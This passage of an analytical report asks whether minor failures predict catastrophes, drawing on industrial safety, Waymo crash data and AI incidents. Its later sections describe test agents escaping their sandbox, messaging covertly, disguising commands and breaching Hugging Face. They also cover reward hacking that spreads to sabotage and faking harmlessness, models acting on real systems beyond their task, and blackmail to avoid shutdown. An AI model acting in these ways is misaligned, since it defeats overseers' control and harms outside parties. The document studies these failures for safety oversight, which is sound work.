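| 1 | Releases of material with the most serious consequences | A leak that kills a worker | Yes |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak above a set quantity | Yes |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A tower filled beyond its safe limit | No |
| 4 | Performance of the safety management system | Overdue inspections of equipment | No |

Under the standard, Tiers 3 and 4 are meant for use inside a company because the measures depend on each plant's design and procedures. A refinery that fits more alarms, for example, may record more challenges to its safety systems than one that leaves the same problems undetected. The association represents the companies that would have to publish the figures, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the technical reason is sound. Regulators therefore can't compare refineries using the measures that could have warned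 of an overflowing tower.

Even the comparable tiers have a flaw. Companies calculate Tier 1 and Tier 2 rates per 200,000 hours worked, as they do for injuries, so a refinery's rate improves if it hires more office staff and has the same number of leaks.

### From a count to a risk

To turn a count of minor events into an estimate of risk, an analyst has to weight each type of event by its conditional probability of catastrophe:

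Catastrophe rate = Σ (rᵢ × pᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the yearly rate of precursor type i, and pᵢ is that type's conditional probability. The types must not overlap, or the sum will count some risks twice.

Suppose operator A has 100 minor events a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a catastrophe, and operator B has 10, each with a one-in-10,000 chance.

- Operator A: 100 × 10^-6 = 10^-4, or one catastrophe every 10,000 years.
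- Operator B: 10 × 10^-4 = 10^-3, or one every 1,000 years.

B has a tenth as many events but ten times the risk, so a regulator that ranked the two by number of events would inspect the less risky one.

If a third operator has both sets of events and eliminates 90 of the less dangerous ones, its event count falls by 82% but its risk falls by only 8%.

For the formula to give a useful answer, a precursor has to meet five conditions:

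1. A shared causal path. The precursor must lie on a sequence that leads to the catastrophe. If it doesn't, p is zero, and counting more events adds nothing.
2. Known remaining barriers. Analysts must know which barriers were left, how likely each was to fail and whether one failure would make another more likely. Otherwise they can't calculate p.
3. A stable system. The technology and the way people use it must change slowly enough for a value of p based on past data to apply now.
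4. Near-complete detection. If many events go unnoticed or unreported, the recorded r will be too low, and a change in reporting will look like a change in safety.
5. Enough events. With only a few events, nobody can tell a real change in r from chance.

The second and third conditions can partly replace each other. If the system is stable and has produced enough catastrophes, an analyst can estimate p without a model of the barriers by dividing the number of catastrophes by the number of precursors. The rarest catastrophes have happened too few times for this method, so estimating p for them requires a model.

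### How real measures compare

Personal injury rates at refineries don't meet the first condition, and better statistics can't fix that. Rockfalls in mines meet it, as did the vapour releases at Texas City. Both examples suggest that a regulator should choose precursors by the kind of accident they could lead to, not by how little harm they did. The railway studies suggest that near misses and accidents of the same kind share many causes, though perhaps not all.

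The NRC's event trees come closest to meeting the second condition. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, which struck two neighbouring nuclear plants, showed the value of knowing the barriers. At Fukushima Daiichi, three reactors melted down. At Fukushima Daini, one of four outside power lines survived, and Wheatley and colleagues credit this and the operators' outstanding work with preventing core damage. An analyst who knew only that a tsunami had flooded Daini could not tell how close it had come to a meltdown.

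Few industries have comparable models. Even for nuclear plants outside the United States, Wheatley and colleagues had to convert scores on an international severity scale into probabilities, and they describe the results as very imprecise. Yorio and Moore's data could help a regulator decide which mines to inspect, but their study does not model what keeps a rockfall from killing someone.

Minor failures can predict disasters only if the relationship between the two is stable, and safety improvements tend to change it. After Three Mile Island, precursors at US reactors became less dangerous but not rarer, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, additional safeguards and weaker links between failures. An analyst who applied the old conditional probabilities to the new events would have missed the improvement. The sixteenfold change in US aviation took little more than a decade.

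Detection depends on whether anyone would notice a missing report. According to Sattison, the NRC's resident inspectors would soon discover a failure to report. Voluntary systems have no such check, and at Reagan National they missed most of the encounters visible on radar. Reports may also be unreliable. In the confidential system that supplied many of Wright's near misses, staff judged that a third of the reported incidents could have killed someone. Wright suggests that some may have exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously.

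Distinguishing a real change from chance takes more events than many managers expect. If a company has ten precursors one year and five the next, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. For a fall from 40 to 20, the figure is about 1%. The NRC's precursors come closest to meeting the other four conditions, but the important precursors are too rare to show a trend.

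A regulator can count more events by including less dangerous ones, as the NRC does. This makes the count more precise, but the added events contribute little to the total risk, so the count may mostly reflect events that are unimportant. Regulators can avoid this trade-off when a large fleet of similar machines has many accidents at every level of severity, and road vehicles are the clearest case.

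## What do self-driving cars show about minor crashes as a measure of serious ones?

Waymo's driverless taxis have fewer minor crashes per mile than human drivers, and so far their advantage in serious crashes is even larger. No other use of AI has a record good enough to support such a comparison. The comparison is possible for Waymo because it runs many similar vehicles and publishes their mileage, human drivers on the same streets provide a benchmark, and federal regulators require reports of crashes much less serious than fatal ones.

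### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A crash is reportable only if the system was on during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

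NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) set the current thresholds, which took effect that June:

| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Level 2 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or a towed vehicle | The same, except for towing |
| The 15th of the next month | Damage above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

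A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order sets no penalty for the crash itself. NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects.

Earlier versions of the reporting order required companies to report crashes with any property damage. The 2025 amendment dropped this requirement for most crashes in which another vehicle bumps into an automated one and does little damage. A fall in reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new threshold rather than safer driving.

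The order requires companies to report low-severity failures but not near misses. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports because of the extra burden on companies. It also declined to require mileage, explaining that the order is meant to give early warning, not to compare technologies. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a company's crash rate unless it publishes its mileage.

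### Why California dropped disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) long required companies testing self-driving cars to report "disengagements", when the software gave up control or the safety driver took over. According to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, this requirement did not apply to vehicles operating under deployment permits, so the measure left out the commercial services.

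Journalists and investors often used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo with 13,219. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven about 1.45 million miles with 110. Six events are so few that Baidu's true figure could have been anywhere from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles.

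More driving would have narrowed that range, but the comparison would still have been unfair. Companies chose where to test and used their own judgement about which takeovers to report. A company with cautious safety drivers on difficult streets would look worse than one that tested on quiet roads and told its drivers to wait before taking over. Many takeovers weren't needed to prevent a crash, and nobody knew what share were.

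California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, the state's DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now provide data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size and speed and the weather it operates in. Hard braking is often a sign of a near miss, so California now collects some information that NHTSA does not require.

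### Estimating crashes from close calls

Traffic researchers can estimate a crash rate without waiting for crashes. They use video or sensors to measure the time-to-collision in each encounter, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. In a crash, this time reaches zero. They fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to zero using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of rare, extreme events.

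*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes two ways to choose the encounters. Analysts can take the closest one in each block of time, such as an hour, or every encounter below a threshold. With a threshold of d seconds, the chance that an encounter below it ends in a crash is:

P = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how widely the closest encounters are spread, and ξ describes how quickly the most extreme ones become rare. Suppose a junction has 40 encounters a week below 1.5 seconds, and the fitted values are σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.1. Then P = 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. The junction has 2,080 such encounters a year, so the analyst should expect about two crashes a year.

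*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that this method needs no crash records and does not assume a fixed ratio of close calls to crashes. But the method assumes that the curve continues smoothly beyond the observed encounters, and small errors in the curve greatly change the estimated number of crashes. In the example, the formula would give about 14 crashes a year in the limit as ξ approaches 0, but none if ξ were −0.2. With only one week's 40 encounters, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.14, so the analyst could not tell these cases apart.

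The assumption may also be wrong for some crashes. Falling asleep at the wheel differs in kind from braking a little late, so a curve fitted to alert drivers' close calls could miss that danger entirely. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites studies in which extreme-value methods predicted crash frequency better than regression did, but that comparison does not show that either method is accurate enough for a regulator.

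The 100-Car Study tested the link between near-crashes and real crashes, though not the extreme-value calculation. Researchers at Virginia Tech put cameras and sensors in 100 cars around Washington, DC, and recorded about two million miles of driving. They found 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes, or about nine near-crashes per crash. A 2010 analysis by Feng Guo and colleagues found a strong relationship between the frequencies of the two, although analyzing near-crashes tended to underestimate the danger of particular risk factors. Only 15 of the 82 crashes were reported to police, so the study mostly linked near-crashes to minor crashes, and it could not show whether either predicted deaths.

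### Does the advantage hold for serious injuries?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways and adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes, and number expected at the human rate |
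|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183, against 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80, against 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3, against 58 |

The approximate counts in the last column are calculated from Waymo's published differences. The size of the reduction in serious crashes is uncertain because there were only three, but allowing for chance variation in that count, it is still roughly 85% to 99%.

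Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but it takes its crash data from public federal reports and publishes what others need to repeat the calculation. The injury benchmark includes an upward adjustment because human drivers do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The serious-injury benchmark is not adjusted, but Waymo's own count of serious crashes may be slightly low because it includes only those it can confirm with a police report.

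An independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a similar pattern. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 involving several companies' vehicles and judged 78% too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to police. After excluding these, they compared the remaining driverless Waymo crashes, over about 50 million miles, with police-reported crashes by human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all the remaining crashes and 81% lower for those with injuries.

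Teoh and colleagues note that many of the cars were empty, which reduces the number of people who can be hurt. In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, nobody was in the car. This helps explain the injury figures but not the airbag figures, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Minor crashes correctly indicated early on that Waymo's cars would have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier Waymo comparison, over 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only one or two serious-injury crashes over that distance, too few for a useful comparison.

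They would have underestimated the reduction in serious crashes. The benchmarks imply that human drivers have about 57 serious crashes for every 1,000 with an injury. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes gives about 10 serious ones, but there were three. If the true expectation were 10, the probability of three or fewer would be about 1%. The ratio of minor accidents to serious ones, which varied widely in workplace studies, also differs between human and automated drivers.

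One likely reason is that Waymo has reduced some types of crash much more than others. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, while front-to-rear crashes are 48% below it. About half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear, compared with a sixth of the human total. This supports Hale's argument that each kind of accident should have its own triangle.

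These results do not extend to self-driving cars in general. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo because its competitors publish little or no mileage. Even within Waymo's fleet, serious crashes are too rare to use for ranking cities. Los Angeles has the highest rate of injury crashes but no recorded serious crashes.

### What nobody yet knows about deaths

Teoh and colleagues recorded no fatal crashes involving Waymo. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would average about 1.1 fatal crash involvements, and would have none about a third of the time by chance.

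Waymo's larger total of 271.3 million miles is still too small to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the same human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet half as deadly would have about three, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

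The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but the size of that second reduction is uncertain. Human and automated drivers differ in the share of their injury crashes that are serious, and they may also differ in the share of their serious crashes that kill someone. The figures also exclude freeways, where cars travel faster, and combine many versions of Waymo's software. A faulty update could make the whole fleet more dangerous at once, and years of safe driving with older versions would not rule that out.

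### Cruise and the missing part of the report

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

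Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's DMV said Cruise had also shown its officials video only up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reporting under the Standing General Order. That November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Both federal penalties were for withholding information that Cruise had to report because of the crash, not for hitting or dragging the pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

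A count of minor crashes would probably not have revealed Cruise's worst failure, which was in what its car did after an unusual collision. Exposing that failure probably required a detailed report of a similar event or a test designed to provoke one. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to report to police, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but without Cruise's mileage nobody could convert those shares into comparable rates.

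### What carries over to other AI systems

Regulators of general-purpose AI could copy the reporting rules for self-driving cars. They could require prompt reports of low-severity failures, penalise companies for leaving out important facts, and collect data on how much each system is used. Without usage data, regulators couldn't tell whether more reports meant that a product was more dangerous or that more people were using it.

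Matching failures to usage is difficult even for cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided self-driving incidents from a general AI incident database by the miles driven in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. But the incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses and software anomalies that a human driver would never report to police. General-purpose AI has no agreed equivalent of a mile, since one request may be for a recipe and another may start an agent that works for a day with access to a company's files.

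The predictive value of minor crashes is harder to transfer to other AI systems. A scraped bumper and a fatal collision can both begin when a car fails to keep its distance, and the difference often depends on speed, angle and who is in the way. Engineers have measured those factors for decades, and the factors affect every vehicle in much the same way. Self-driving cars therefore come close to meeting the five conditions for a useful precursor, at least for injuries on city streets. No comparable physical process connects a chatbot that invents a legal case with an AI agent that helps someone attack a power grid, so the first kind of failure may be no help in predicting the second.

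## Do minor AI failures predict catastrophic ones?

Minor AI failures have been warning signs of worse failures of the same kind, but nobody can yet turn a count of them into a probability of catastrophe. In the clearest case, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026, after two months of smaller incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It tested many copies of its models at once, each working as an agent that carried out a long task without human direction. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it still meant each agent to stay in an isolated environment, with no contact with the others. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the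 rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

On 8 July, agents found a way to leave one another messages in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used flaws in that service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they then entered Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using login credentials they found exposed online. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of its server processes, gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other companies.

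METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI for catastrophic risks, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

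The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, though early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of making contact. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

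OpenAI did not link the agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. An alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July prompted the investigation that found the link. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and notes that OpenAI's report omits the instructions the agents received.

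### What the investigators could not establish

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They and the company agreed on seven questions to answer about events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all their evidence dates from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, the two questions that bear most directly on whether smaller failures could have predicted the breach.

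The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to delegate most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its account was misleading. Agents also disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were small trials.

OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls on drafting and redaction. The staff stand by their conclusions. The main events are well supported because OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's records agree on them.

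### Other incidents and how to classify them

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. The collection began with a pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. None disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

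The 44 cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. METR picked 18 of them as the most interesting from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cases of successful cheating. Another 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more than its competitors.

Anthropic has reported further incidents since. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic's tests produced 20 incomplete applications this way, none of which the department processed. In another test, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

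Some of these events did harm and others did not:

| Event | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent tries to get round its internet block, 8 May | The attempt fails | Near miss |
| Agents overload OpenAI's software service, 4 July | The service goes down | Low-severity failure |
| Agents plant altered software inside OpenAI, from 9 July | OpenAI finds no evidence that any other task ran it | Near miss |
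| Agents break into Hugging Face, July | Another company loses private data and credentials | Low-severity failure |
| A model files visa applications, May and August | Nobody processes them | Near miss |
| A model sends police a false tip, July | The police receive a false report | Low-severity failure |

METR's 44 cases include both low-severity failures and near misses. An agent that fabricates results for a real user has caused a low-severity failure, while an agent that escapes a test environment and does nothing further has caused at most a near miss.

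Calling an event a "near miss" also implies that it could have been part of a sequence leading to catastrophe. That is hard to argue for the visa forms, although a model that mistakes a live system for a practice one could do much more damage elsewhere. The strongest candidates in METR's list are the incidents closest to what would be required for a "rogue deployment", in which copies of a model run outside anyone's control.

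### Did smaller incidents come before the breach?

OpenAI's records contain a series of earlier incidents involving the same software service:

- 8 May: an agent with a task it could not complete offline tried to reach the internet through the service, and failed.
- 12 and 13 May: agents began leaving each other notes there. Another agent, which did have internet access, used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file.
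- 26 May: agents reached the internet through the service. At about this time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.
- 26 June: agents gained administrator control of the service.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- 4 and 5 July: the agents' activity knocked the service out. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents had found another way out by the next day.

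This is a closer match than most of the industrial cases because the earlier incidents involved the same kind of behaviour and the same service, and on 13 May the same outside company. As before the crash of TWA Flight 514, the people who needed the warning were not the ones who had it. The managers who handled the July outage did not know the significance of the messages. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

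The earlier incidents may also have helped to cause the breach. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. A later review found that forbidden communication between agents and attempts to probe the test environment both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had rewarded some of the probing. If the earlier incidents did contribute to the breach, stopping those minor failures in May might have made the July model less likely to attack.

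Investigators who look back from a breach will nearly always find warnings. Judging how predictive the May incidents were would require knowing how many similar series of incidents were not followed by a breach, and nobody has published that figure. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the late May activity on Hugging Face with the July intrusion.

Other cases support a link, with the same limitation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that only one of the 20 visa applications dates from May and that the other 19 followed in August. Anthropic's models also reached real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's assessment of these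 incidents found that the models had disregarded signs that the internet was real and had taken harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company had already described milder forms of both problems in documents on earlier models.

### Does cheating spread to worse conduct?

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, tested whether minor misbehaviour can lead to serious misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by cheating. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme that they knew could be cheated on. They never trained it to do anything worse than cheat.

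Once the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of other misconduct rose sharply. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, roughly half of its answers involved private reasoning on how to appear harmless. It also cooperated with fictional attackers.

This is the best evidence for a common-cause hypothesis in AI, because the researchers changed the minor failure and saw the serious ones follow. But the serious misconduct occurred in tests, and the researchers had chosen conditions that made cheating easy to learn.

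The same experiment also gives a reason to distrust counts of minor failures. In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Two models can therefore have almost the same rate of minor failures but very different rates of serious ones, and a regulator who knew only the cheating rate could not have told these two apart.

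### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tried to use the small sample to predict how a model would behave across the large one. For each prompt, they estimated the probability p that the model would respond with a particular harmful behaviour, then studied how the highest p in a sample grows with the number of prompts, n.

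They converted each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and found that the highest score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. This means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts has p = 1 in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 has p = 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast continues as follows:

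| Prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Probability of the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | about 1 in 50 |

Traffic researchers use extreme value theory to estimate crashes from close calls. Jones and colleagues applied it to AI models and found that it could predict the emergence of several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

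This result is useful to a developer deciding whether a model is ready for release. It supports extrapolating from a few prompts to many, for one model and one behaviour, if the later prompts resemble the earlier ones. A regulator counting minor failures would need to extrapolate from a mild behaviour to a severe one, which the result does not support. It also cannot account for agents that learn from each other, as those at OpenAI did.

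### Five reasons the link might fail

The NRC can calculate a conditional core damage probability because engineers largely agree on how a reactor core melts. Nobody has an accepted account of the steps from an agent that cheats in a test to an agent that causes mass deaths. The best reply is that a regulator can study part of a path without knowing all of it. In the OpenAI case, the steps from a first failed escape to reaching another company's servers have now been documented, and a regulator could measure how often agents that reach one step go on to the next.

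Developers also replace their models within months, so a probability estimated for one model may be out of date before analysts publish it. METR's collection includes 13 incidents involving Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but by July the company was testing Mythos 5. However, successive models share training methods and data, and some failures recur even across companies. METR notes that other developers' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. Knowledge about kinds of failure can therefore remain useful after a model is replaced, even if that model's failure rates no longer apply.

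Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. A model that behaves well only under observation would produce fewer minor failures in tests than elsewhere. Models may also behave worse when they think they are being tested. Anthropic's models caused some of their incidents while disregarding evidence that they were not in a test. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in its public products. The remedy is to count failures in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. METR believes that most of the 24 incidents it took from public documents happened in real use.

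Training can also remove a visible failure without removing its cause. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model standard safety training based on chat conversations. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave when working as an agent. A regulator that counted bad answers in conversations would have seen an improvement. In the experiment, more varied safety training removed most of the problem. A regulator could therefore require developers to show how they fixed a failure and to test the fix in settings they had not trained on.

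*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why a fixed list of failures would not be enough. The original 2025 study reported experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. A year later, the researchers described four more kinds of failure: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

The hardest objection to answer is that misuse may involve no accidental failure beforehand. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the model may work exactly as its user intended. Misuse does have its own precursors, such as blocked requests and smaller attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases, which is a serious warning about AI-assisted hacking. But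 a determined attacker can divide requests among several accounts or run an open model privately, and may then leave no trace for a developer to report.

### How an indicator can improve while risk rises

Several of these objections concern the probability that a minor event escalates to catastrophe, which a simple count of events leaves out. Suppose one model causes 1,000 minor events a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of escalating. Its successor causes half as many, but each is ten times as likely to escalate.

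- Old model: 1,000 × 10^-6 = 10^-3, or one catastrophe expected every 1,000 years.
- New model: 500 × 10^-5 = 5 × 10^-3, or one every 200 years.

The indicator has improved by 50%, but the risk has risen fivefold. This is plausible in AI because the advances that help a model avoid clumsy mistakes also make it better at completing a harmful sequence once it starts one. Aviation changed in the opposite direction, as jet accidents became more common but much less deadly.

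### What a clean record is worth

Anthropic's risk assessments rely partly on its record with earlier models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk that the company's models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still argues that experience with earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment in the newer ones unlikely. Its stated limitations include that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may detect tests more often than the company thinks.

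Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of that argument in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its training in good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

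If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence about more capable models. Suppose that agents attempt some dangerous action once in 10,000 tasks, and that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A million tasks would then produce, on average, 100 attempts and 0.1 successes, so there is about a 90% chance that no attempt succeeds. If a new model makes attempts at the same rate but succeeds one time in ten, another million tasks would produce ten successes on average.

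In both cases the agents make about 100 attempts. A regulator that counted attempts would therefore have had a warning while the record was still clean, if it also had a measure of what the new model could do.

Capabilities are also changing quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

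### Attempts to borrow the nuclear method

Some researchers are trying to build the missing risk models. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a procedure based on methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors start from a list of an AI system's properties, such as its abilities and its access to tools, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each pathway in broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions.

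*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) divides nine types of cyberattack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. A computer simulation combines these estimates into a range for the total harm.

These models can show which assumptions matter most, but many of their inputs are experts' guesses. The NRC's event trees use failure rates from equipment that operators have tested for decades. No comparable data exist on how often a monitor misses a dangerous action by a new AI model, or how often staff who receive an alert decide to carry on.

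The barriers around AI agents may also depend on each other more than those in a reactor. Suppose that each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they fail independently, the expected number of escapes is 1.2. If they can share what they find, there is still about a 70% chance that at least one finds a way out, but then all 1,200 can use it, so the expected number rises to about 840. Sharing had a similarly large effect at OpenAI. Of 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

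A model that included this dependence would be useful even if its final number were inaccurate. Analysts could run each new incident through it, as the NRC does, and see which of its assumptions had failed.

### The five conditions applied

The industrial evidence suggested that a precursor must meet five conditions before anyone can use it to estimate the risk of disaster. AI failures partly meet some of these conditions.

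Only some minor AI failures share a causal path with catastrophic ones. An agent that evades its restrictions is doing something that a loss of control would also require, while a chatbot that invents a legal case is not. The two kinds of failure should therefore not be counted together.

Developers can list the **remaining barriers**, but they can rarely say how likely each is to fail. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI has an interest in the result, and it made the estimate after the event, using a monitor it had since improved. The estimate also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, although they had let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

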